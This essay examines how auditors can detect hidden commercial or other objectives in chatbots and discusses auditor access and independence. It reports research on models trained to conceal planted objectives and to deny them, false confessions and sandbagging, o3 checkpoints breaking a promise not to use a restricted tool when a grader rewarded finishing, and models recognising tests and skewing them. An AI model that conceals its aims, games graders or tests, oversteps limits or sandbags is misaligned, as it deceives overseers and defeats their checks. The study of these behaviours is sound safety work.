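A system is the subject of an audit when the auditor observes its behaviour or inner workings. It is an instrument when it does part of the auditor's work, such as writing test questions. It is a witness when the auditor accepts its statements about itself, and a judge when the auditor accepts its verdict on a system's answers.

Suppose a travel agency's chatbot recommends the Harbour hotel more often when the agency earns a commission. An auditor can count these recommendations without having to trust the chatbot. But if the chatbot writes that it never favours partner hotels, the auditor learns something only if such statements tend to be true.

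The table shows which roles the audited system itself has to play in each kind of audit. Its last column lists work that other AI models can do.

| Method | Examined | Instrument | Witness or judge | Work for other AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading published aims, code and company records | No | No | No | Searching long files |
| Searching training data | No | No | No | Ranking texts by meaning |
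| Counterfactual tests, comparison with other chatbots | Yes | No | No | Writing questions, scoring answers |
| Inferring the objective from behaviour or the reward | Yes | No | No | Proposing objectives, scoring answers |
| Inspecting and steering activations | Yes | No | No | Describing features |
| Prefilling, other personas | Yes | Yes | No | Writing prompts |
| Changing the model's beliefs about what training rewards | Yes | No | No | Writing documents |
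| Asking the model about its aims | Yes | No | Yes | Sorting answers |
| Training the model to describe itself | Yes | No | Yes | Scoring descriptions |
| Letting an AI agent run the audit | Yes | Only if the agent runs on the same model | Only if the same model scores the results | Questioning the system, scoring transcripts |

When auditors use prefilling, the audited model supplies clues, such as terms to search for in the training data. Auditors don't have to trust the model's text, because they can check whether the training data contains matching documents.

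### The circularity argument

The case against asking the system has four steps:

1. An auditor suspects that training taught a chatbot to favour its developer's income.
2. The chatbot's answer to a question about its aims is a product of the same training.
3. Training favours answers that score well, and a polite denial may score well whether or not it is true. The developer can also train the chatbot to give that denial.
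4. A chatbot with the leaning and one without it would therefore both deny having it, so the denial doesn't help the auditor tell them apart.

The model in the auditing game fits this description. When Anthropic's researchers asked it about its goals and behaviour, it revealed its knowledge of reward-model errors in only 0.2% of conversations. If an auditor starts out thinking a chatbot is 50% likely to have a hidden objective, and expects a chatbot with one to deny it 99.8% of the time and a chatbot without one to deny it every time, a denial lowers that probability only to 0.998 / (0.998 + 1), or 49.95%. The auditor learns almost nothing from the answer.

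Before the researchers trained the model to conceal its objective, it sometimes revealed the objective when asked to explain itself. They changed this partly by adding to its training documents an invented claim that reward models give such admissions very low scores. Because the model tended to favor responses that reward models score highly, the claim gave it a reason to hide that tendency.

Admissions are also weak evidence, since AuditBench's models made false confessions when steered toward honesty. A chatbot's training data probably includes many articles about technology companies that chase engagement, so the chatbot might describe itself in the same terms when asked a leading question.

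Even an honest chatbot could report only some of the interests it encodes. It can repeat a commission clause in its system prompt because it receives that text, but it can't read the weights in its reward the same way. And if a company releases the version that keeps people chatting longest, it chooses that version after training it, so nothing in the training could reveal the reason for the choice.

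The circularity arises only when the auditor treats the chatbot's description of its behaviour as a substitute for measuring it. Training also shapes the chatbot's hotel recommendations, but the argument doesn't discredit these as evidence, because they are the behaviour the auditor wants to measure.

### What models can report about themselves

Models have some knowledge of their own tendencies. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in models and then trained the models to conceal them. Before the concealment training, all the models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it confessed frequently, but most of the models that had learned from example conversations didn't confess reliably. A leaning that a chatbot picks up from users' ratings is more like the second kind, because no text in its training describes it.

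*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests self-reports by inserting known representations into a model's activations and checking whether its answers reflect them. It concludes that current models have at least a limited, functional form of introspection. It also warns that models may make up claims about their states, since their training data include examples of people introspecting.

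*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to predict features of their own responses, such as the second character of their reply to a given prompt. The models predicted their own responses better than other models trained on the same facts did. This advantage might come from privileged access to their own workings, but the paper points out that it could also come from differences in the models' training data and built-in tendencies. A prediction about a character is also much easier to check than a model's explanation of why it recommended a hotel.

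Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to give better reports. Their method has four steps:

1. They make many copies of a model and train each to show a known behaviour, such as playing a car mechanic who downplays safety problems.
2. They train one small add-on, the adapter, that makes each copy describe its behaviour when asked.
3. In a further round of training, they reward accurate descriptions over invented ones.
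4. They attach the adapter to a copy with an unknown behaviour and ask about it.

In AuditBench, an agent with the adapter identified the planted behaviour in 59% of audits. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their best tool, so the adapter's lead may be only one percentage point.

The adapter did less well at finding a common cause. On a rebuilt version of the auditing game's model, it revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but the model never stated that it was trying to get high ratings from reward models. A similar result in a commercial audit would be a list of a chatbot's sales habits that didn't reveal that the chatbot favours sales.

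A developer's own leaning would probably be present in the original model before anyone trained an adapter on copies of it. Shenoy and colleagues tested this situation with two behaviours, one of which was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Neither model revealed its behaviour under direct questioning. The adapter revealed the behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when the researchers added them after training the adapter, but in only 8% and 10% when the behaviours were there from the start.

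These are clear improvements on zero, but the adapter also reports behaviours the model does not have, particularly when attached to the original model. In a test for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), it reported sandbagging in 33.0% of answers from two models that sandbagged and 15.8% from comparable models that did not. If an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion, one such report raises it to only about 19%. Still, the auditor can calculate this because the researchers measured the adapter's error rates on models with known behaviours. Nobody has such error rates for an ordinary chatbot's statement that it has no commercial aims.

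### Using a self-report as a lead

The team that failed in Anthropic's auditing game once came close to the answer, when it asked the model to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10 and got an average of 8.5. The rating wasn't proof, but it was a good reason to test whom the model was trying to please.

Factual questions can also work better than questions about motives. The model usually hid its objective, but it could list all 52 reward-model errors when Anthropic's researchers asked it to explain the fictional Oxford study that first described them. An auditor of a travel chatbot might therefore learn more by asking which hotel chains have partnerships with the agency than by asking whether the chatbot is biased.

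The auditor then has to turn the answer into a prediction that could fail. Suppose a chatbot writes that it tries to keep conversations going. The auditor can count how often it asks another question after solving the user's problem, and compare that rate with other chatbots' rates. The auditor drops the lead if the rate is no higher. If it is much higher, the count is the evidence, and it would be just as good if the idea had come from a newspaper instead of the chatbot.

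An auditor can reasonably suspect that a commercial or other interest influences a chatbot's answers even if the chatbot doesn't mention it. In the experiment with drug advertisements, for example, the ads changed which drugs the models chose, but most responses didn't mention the ad as a reason.

### A choice between the grader and the developer

Asking a model whether it cares more about its reward than about its developer's wishes would be circular in the same way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid this, which is to change what the model believes and watch what it does. The study is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

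A grader is the automated process that scores a model's output, such as a reward model. The researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to recognise, because it behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. The experiment therefore puts the two in conflict:

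1. The researchers pick a feature of computer code that has two equally good forms, such as single or double quotation marks.
2. A language model writes thousands of fictional memos, articles and transcripts. They state that the grader rewards one form and that another authority prefers the other. This authority is either users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law, which serves as a control because it should matter little to the model.
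3. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. Both copies work on the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each form appears.

For double quotation marks, the measure is

gap = share of double quotes when the grader wants them and the other authority doesn't − share when the other authority wants them and the grader doesn't

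A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The test needs a second authority because of what happened in early trials, when the documents described only one. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required a certain coding style. The model adopted the style because it concluded that the leadership would support the law. Similarly, a model whose goal is to help users might copy the grader's preference because it assumes that users share it.

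To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps correctly indicated which authority each model had been trained to please.

They then applied it to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that built its abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the checkpoints generally sided with the grader more as training went on. Their choices between the other authorities changed much less.

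Another test was about honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but needed that tool to finish the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
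|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents. The large change came from the model's belief that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its developer's leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, reports a similar result for a test in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

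The models' written reasoning would have been a poorer measure. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but chose their final action to satisfy it in 39–42%, so in some transcripts they must have done this without mentioning the grader.

Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler than training on documents, but models can recognise such a prompt as a test. In one transcript, a model chose the users' preference because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice. Højmark and colleagues selected their example transcripts, so the transcripts don't show how common the problem is, but they do show that a model can spoil a behavioural test without saying anything about itself. An audit can work without the system's testimony, but only if the system behaves as it would in ordinary use.

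### What the reward-seeking study means for commercial interests

The study does not directly address profit, but it is relevant because rewards can include proxies for commercial goals. A reward-seeking chatbot that believes its grader rewards longer conversations may prolong them even if the developer's published aim forbids this. The auditor then has to find out which behaviour the reward favours, as well as what the developer intended.

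An auditor could also adapt the method to test hotel recommendations instead of quotation marks. One copy of a chatbot would learn from documents that its developer earns a commission from the Harbour and that travellers prefer the Station. The other copy would learn the reverse. If the first copy recommended the Harbour in 35% of conversations and the second in 60%, the gap would be −25 percentage points, meaning that the chatbot favoured travellers' preferences. A positive gap would mean that it favoured its developer's income. A gap near zero would be harder to interpret, because the chatbot might not have learned the facts in the documents. Højmark and colleagues found that models often failed to recall the planted facts in some of their tests.

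The original study came closest to this design when it pitted users against OpenAI's leadership. The gap between the two stayed small, but the study tested a choice of quotation marks, on which no money depends.

Its results also apply only to the situations tested, mostly programming, and the checkpoints differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers matched the length and variety of the two authorities' documents but can't rule out that some other difference between the documents favoured the grader. An outside auditor would also need the developer's help, because the method requires training copies of the model.

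### AI agents as auditors

Petri, an open-source program from Anthropic, uses AI models to do much of an audit. It takes a short description of a scenario, holds a conversation with the audited model and has a judge model score the transcript. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri three times on each of 106 standard scenarios, with up to 15 turns per conversation. They gave their auditing agent summaries of the 50 most suspicious conversations with each model.

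The summaries lowered the agent's overall success rate, but their effect varied by behavior. With them, the agent identified models that deferred to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 without them, but it identified models that withheld information to protect animals in only 37 of 64, compared with 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Many of the standard scenarios involve opportunities for sabotage. An auditor looking for commercial interests would have to write scenarios about purchases, subscriptions and rival products instead.

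In this benchmark, Claude models wrote the example conversations and documents that taught the planted behaviours, questioned the audited models, scored Petri's transcripts and decided whether a model had confessed. The audited models were versions of Meta's Llama, so Claude wasn't auditing itself. But an investigator may find it easier to guess behaviours that a related model described, which would inflate the success rates. A shared blind spot is a larger danger for an audit of interests. If all Claude models classified mild praise of Anthropic as ordinary helpfulness, a Claude agent could read many such answers without reporting any of them.

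### Judges from the same few companies

LLM judges may prefer answers from themselves or related models. Arbabi and Kerschbaum cite earlier research on this bias and guard against it by using two judges, from OpenAI and Google, to compare eight chatbots from other companies. This precaution is sensible, but an auditor who wanted to include ChatGPT would need a different judge. The precaution also didn't cover the questions, which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote.

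An auditor can measure self-preference by having two companies' judges score both companies' answers. Suppose the average scores out of 10 are:

| | Company A's answers | Company B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's judge | 8 | 6 |
| Company B's judge | 7 | 7 |

The combined self-preference is (8 − 7) − (6 − 7) = 2 points. Comparing both sets of answers removes the effect of any difference in general strictness between the judges. But the result doesn't show whether A's judge overrates A's answers, B's judge overrates B's, or both do. To find out, the auditor needs ratings from a source that favours neither company, such as people who don't know which company wrote each answer.

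An auditor who uses two judges from different companies can also measure how much they agree. The table shows how much Arbabi and Kerschbaum's judges agreed about the same answers.

| Scale | Questions on China | Questions on American politics | Questions on Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points (share of identical ratings) | 92.2% | 88.7% | 91.0% |
| 4 points (weighted kappa) | 0.387 | 0.365 | 0.556 |
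| 7 points (weighted kappa) | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.760 |
| 10 points (weighted kappa) | 0.845 | 0.489 | 0.838 |

Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The figures in the first row look better partly because they aren't corrected for chance. If each judge flagged one answer in eight at random, they would agree 78% of the time, so the 92.2% would correspond to a kappa of (0.922 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or about 0.64.

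DeepSeek's and Meta's chatbots deviated so strongly that these disagreements didn't matter. But one judge might detect a subtle preference for one hotel chain when another doesn't. Changing the judge also made a large difference to the results of the flight-booking experiments.

Agreement also can't reveal an error that both judges make, such as mistaking an overcautious safety filter for censorship. Arbabi and Kerschbaum's embedding distances need no judge and can catch some shared errors. All four embedding models they tried led to the same conclusions about the suspected chatbots. But embedding models also learn from data and can mislead, as the false alarms on American politics show.

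### Checking judges against people

Having people label a sample of the same answers can reveal errors that judges share. The auditor should do this separately for each company's chatbot. Suppose 10% of every chatbot's answers are biased, and a judge catches 80% of these. It wrongly flags 5% of fair answers from its own company's chatbot and 10% of fair answers from a rival's. It will report bias in 12.5% of its own company's answers and 17% of the rival's, even though the two are equally biased. The auditor can use the human labels to estimate these error rates and correct the reported rates of bias.

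To estimate a false-alarm rate of 5% to within 2 points, the auditor needs about 460 fair answers from each chatbot. People also disagree with one another. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT agreed about 73% of the time. An auditor should therefore report how often people agree with each other as well as how often the judge agrees with them, and shouldn't expect the judge to agree with them much more often than they agree with each other.

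There is a good case for using AI auditors despite these problems. AuditBench compared 13 sets of tools on 56 models, with 16 audits for each combination, for a total of 11,648 audits. One of the successful human teams in Anthropic's game needed 10 hours of work to find the key documents. At that speed, people would need about 58 working years to repeat AuditBench's comparison. They also couldn't audit a model afresh once they knew the answer.

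People aren't neutral or infallible either. A human auditor may depend on the audited company for future work, and critics of an ideology are never wholly independent of the society that produced it. The two people who looked for hidden goals in chatbots' sales replies were often wrong.

It is sensible to have AI judges read every conversation and people check a sample that includes some the judges passed. Suppose a judge flags 300 of 10,000 conversations. If people read only those 300, they can correct false alarms but cannot find biased conversations the judge missed. If they also read 300 of the other 9,700 and find 3 biased ones, the judge has probably missed about 97 in total, though the estimate is rough because it rests on so few cases.

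### How far each method can be independent

An auditor can discover that the shop's ranker favours high margins even though the ranker can't answer questions about itself. Auditing a system's objective therefore doesn't require the system to answer such questions. How much an auditor depends on the system, or on other AI models, varies by method.

An auditor can study company records and training data without the system's help, but depends on the company to hand over complete files.

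Counterfactual tests and comparisons from outside require the system to run and behave normally during the test. They require an AI judge only when the result depends on tone or framing. A simple program can count, for example, how often a chatbot names the Harbour, and people can check the count.

An auditor who infers the objective from the reward can avoid AI judges by comparing the scores of matched pairs of answers. Obj-Disco is less independent because language models both propose the objectives and score the answers, though it checks the scores with several judges. Repeating the analysis with models from another company would be worthwhile.

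Inspecting activations doesn't require the auditor to believe the model. The descriptions of features may come from another language model and may be wrong, but the auditor can test them by steering. The reward-seeking method doesn't rely on the model's testimony either, but it depends heavily on the developer, which in the published study owned the model and helped to design the test.

Only direct questioning and introspection adapters rely on the system's reports about itself. An auditor can use both to form hypotheses and leave their results out of the evidence for the final conclusions.

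An audit by an AI agent can be no more independent than the models that run it. If a developer audits its newest model with a copy of that model, the same model writes the questions, answers them and judges the answers, so a bias in it could affect all three steps. An agent from another company removes that problem but may reflect its own maker's interests. The auditor should therefore run at least two agents from different companies and have people examine the cases on which they disagree, along with a random sample of those on which they agree.

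## Who gets access and who pays the auditor

Even an auditor who doesn't rely on the audited chatbot depends on the company that runs it. The company decides who sees the chatbot's reward and launch records, and it often chooses and pays the auditor. European law limits this discretion for some systems, while in the United States outside access to AI developers still depends largely on the companies' promises.

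### What European law lets an auditor see

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's law on online platforms. Its Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Platforms must name the most significant criteria and explain why some count more than others, but the law firm Freshfields notes that they don't have to disclose every parameter.

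Suppose the shop became a marketplace where other sellers list products, so that Article 27 applied. At λ = 0.05, margin contributes 0.05 of A's score of 0.85 and 0.20 of B's score of 0.90. The shop could argue that user value is the significant criterion and leave margin out of its terms. A customer could reply that margin is significant because it decides which product comes first. Even if the customer won, the shop would only have to list margin as a parameter, not admit that some buyers would have been better off with A.

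Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can see the relevant data and enter the premises, and its fee may not depend on the result. But the platform chooses the auditor. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, platforms and auditors defined key terms inconsistently in the first round of audits, so the value of an audit depended on which firm did it. An auditor who accepts "watch history and location" as a full description of a feed applies a much weaker test than one who asks for the weights. Neither has to ask whose interests the feed serves, because Article 27 requires only a clear description of how it works.

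Article 40 goes further by letting regulators require a very large platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender system, which could include launch tests. Independent researchers vetted by a regulator can request data to study "systemic risks", which include risks to consumer protection. A researcher could therefore ask how often profit margin changes a ranking, if she can present this as a risk to consumers. The platform can ask the regulator to narrow the request to protect trade secrets, but it must propose another way to provide the data.

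The EU's AI Act is more relevant to chatbots. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers must keep technical documentation that includes what the model is designed to optimise for and the reasons for key design choices. The Commission can demand this documentation. If it isn't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model, either itself or through independent experts, and can request access to the source code.

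These powers come close to an audit of objectives, but the rule only requires developers to document what a model optimises, not who profits. A developer could truthfully write "helpfulness and safety, as rated by people" without mentioning that it releases whichever version brings users back most often. Outside researchers have no right to the documentation.

Under competition law, it does matter who benefits. The EU's Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from ranking their own products above similar products from other companies. Like the American airline rule of 1984, this rule is specific about the favoured party. The EU rule would apply to a margin term only if the term favoured the platform's own products.

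### Californian bills and a White House accord

Two California bills from 2025 dealt mainly with who may audit. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. If developers could choose among several such bodies, a lenient one would attract more business. AB 1405, as introduced, would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency, which would also collect reports of misconduct. Registration can help people identify bad auditors, but it doesn't give auditors access to the systems they need to examine.

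On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is voluntary and provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method.

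The outside evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what is intended, so if a shop's owner sets λ to 0.05 on purpose, a ranker that applies it correctly is operating as intended. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended hacking as areas to monitor, and these have little to do with commercial interests.

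### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise. But as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the later negotiations who were cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports.

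Ten days later, Anthropic announced that it had admitted six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares the terms reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

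| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the assessment |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | For Apollo, whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
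| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI said in October that it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major redactions |

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR has the best terms available. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need permission to publish.

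Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers OpenAI's partners credible but concludes that the pilot doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors can speak freely only with employees on a pre-approved list, and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

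This gap would matter a great deal to an audit of commercial interests, because an assessor who sees only technical files is unlikely to find an exchange like the one at Meta about punishing advertising agencies.

Employees may also be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but a rumour alone could make staff more careful around evaluators.

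None of OpenAI's four assessors has been asked to look for commercial interests. Apollo, for example, is examining whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, which would not include a sales bias that the developer wanted. The assessors' access to checkpoints and training data would still help with that search. Obj-Disco needs checkpoints, and auditors in Anthropic's auditing game found the planted objective through the training data. But OpenAI's description of the access doesn't mention A/B results or revenue targets, the records that show commercial aims most clearly at other companies. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and discovery in that case could reach such records.

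Anthropic has compared its arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison fits the daily access, but bank inspectors work for the government, and a bank can't choose different ones the next year.

### Whether black-box access is enough

Before companies began to admit evaluators, researchers disagreed about how much access an audit needs. Casper and colleagues argue that inputs and outputs aren't enough, because an auditor can't try every possible input and can easily miss a behaviour that only a rare one triggers. With access to the weights, the auditor can search for such inputs more efficiently, or train the model further to bring out tendencies that normally stay hidden. They also argue that outputs mix the effects of a system's parts and reveal little about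 how to fix a problem.

AuditBench gives only weak support to the claim about weights, because white-box tools helped its agent with some models but not others.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit but does not settle when an auditor needs more. It notes that this access works with any kind of model, exposes fewer secrets and provides evidence about the system itself rather than a description of it. The paper also says black-box audit results are guaranteed to reflect how a system behaves in practice. That claim is too strong, because DeepSeek-R1 behaved differently on two hosts and a company can recognise test accounts.

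Companies object to deeper access for two main reasons. The first is security. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of the information behind its safety decisions could help malicious actors. Sharing that information with an evaluator also creates another place from which it could be stolen. METR disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

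The second is trade secrecy. Companies worry that an evaluator could take what she learns to a rival, and they have discussed having staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Information about training and computing power is commercially sensitive, but an evaluator may also need it as evidence. This overlap is almost complete in an audit of objectives, because the auditor is looking for λ, which the shop may regard as its most valuable secret.

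Having evaluators work on site solves most of the security problem. A company could use this arrangement, or a secure interface, to provide the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues propose. Anthropic has given METR company hardware and office space, and OpenAI's protocols include a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Evaluators also need enough time. METR and another nonprofit had a total of six days at OpenAI to investigate the July attack on Hugging Face, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they considered less reliable than people.

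An auditor can protect trade secrets by publishing the effect of a setting instead of its value. Suppose she reruns 10,000 of the shop's past searches with λ at 0.05 and at zero. She reports that a different product came first in 800 of them, and that in those cases the customer lost an average of 0.06 of user value. Customers would then know how the setting affects them. Competitors could tell that the shop weighs something against user value, and roughly how much it matters, but they couldn't copy the formula.

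METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that an evaluator can work with partly secret evidence. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) concluded that the section did not adequately support its own conclusion, and criticised its use of a staff survey.

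Auditors who work without a company's invitation need less from it, only protection from being sued or banned for testing its product. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that many speakers at a workshop of researchers and companies supported such "safe harbors". A safe harbour would let someone run the test of ChatGPT's ads with accounts that OpenAI couldn't close, without revealing any of the company's secrets.

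### Who paid the pollution auditors in Gujarat

An auditor with full access may still shade a report to please the company that pays for it. The best evidence on this comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential had to submit an audit every year from a firm that they hired and paid themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants, about half of which they selected at random. For these plants, the researchers changed four things:

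1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool at a fixed rate, initially 45,000 rupees per audit. Plants outside the programme reported paying about 24,000, which was often too little to cover the measurements.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

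To measure how honest audits were under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the other plants. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. Under the new system the share was about 6%, or 23 percentage points lower. Plants under the new system then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

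Some firms audited plants under both systems in the same year, and the result held when the researchers compared each firm's reports under one system with its reports under the other. The difference therefore comes mostly from the incentives, not from better firms joining the programme. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so it is harder to say which incentive mattered most. They have only non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own.

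The old system also had formal safeguards. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and the regulator could ban it for false reports. This history is a reason to doubt that the DSA's similar rules are enough. Restrictions on fees and other business don't remove an auditor's main incentive to be lenient if the platform can choose a more lenient auditor next time.

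### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, but AI audits share, at least in part, the arrangement that caused the problems they found.

| Audit | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant |
| Gujarat, trial | Chance | A central pool |
| DSA | The platform | The platform |
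| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's own funders |

Accenture has the most obvious conflict of interest. It already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, and Anthropic's own criteria include financial independence. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic concedes pooled or government funding would be better than paying Accenture directly.

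Nonprofit evaluators don't charge the AI companies they evaluate, but they still have some ties to them. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to its *Featured Research*. Transluce reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that it received 6% of its 2025 revenue from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted personal donations, and none from the companies themselves. These donors can't easily dictate a finding, but their wealth may depend on a company that Transluce evaluates. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects more broadly that evaluators, AI companies and charities linked to the effective altruism movement share staff, board members and money.

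Central payment would change little for METR, because it depends on Anthropic for access, not income. Some evidence suggests that METR hasn't lost that access by criticising Anthropic. It published its unfavourable review in May, received employee-level access in October and reviewed parts of Anthropic's next report that autumn. But this is one evaluator at one company, and we don't know which critics Anthropic didn't invite.

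Repeat measurements would be harder to use in AI audits than in pollution audits. A second team can measure the same chimney with the same instrument and check the reading against a legal limit. A chatbot may change between two visits, and no law limits how far it may favour its operator. An auditor could still save a copy of the system and specify the test in advance. If she reports a Δ of 0.01 for a travel chatbot's partner hotel and a second team gets 0.14 by running the same test on the saved copy, one of them has made a mistake or skewed the result.

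Random checks also work better in a large market. If a dishonest firm audits ten travel chatbots and a second team repeats 20% of audits, the firm has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping every check. If it audits a single large developer, it has an 80% chance of escaping. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, while only a handful of organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models. Several of those organisations already work with both Anthropic and OpenAI. For developers of these models, repeating every important test would make more sense than random selection. Random assignment is more practical for the many businesses that build products on rented models, and for the platforms that the DSA covers.

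Gujarat's plants probably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports and act on them. The regulator could fine a plant or cut off its electricity. Under the White House accord, by contrast, an evaluator who finds a commission clause reports it to the company's own board. The European Commission can penalise a platform under the DSA, so Europe could test the Gujarat reforms most directly by assigning auditors to platforms and paying them from a common fund. An assigned auditor would also need a legal right of entry. Without one, a company that no longer chose its auditor could still put pressure on the auditor by deciding how much the auditor sees.
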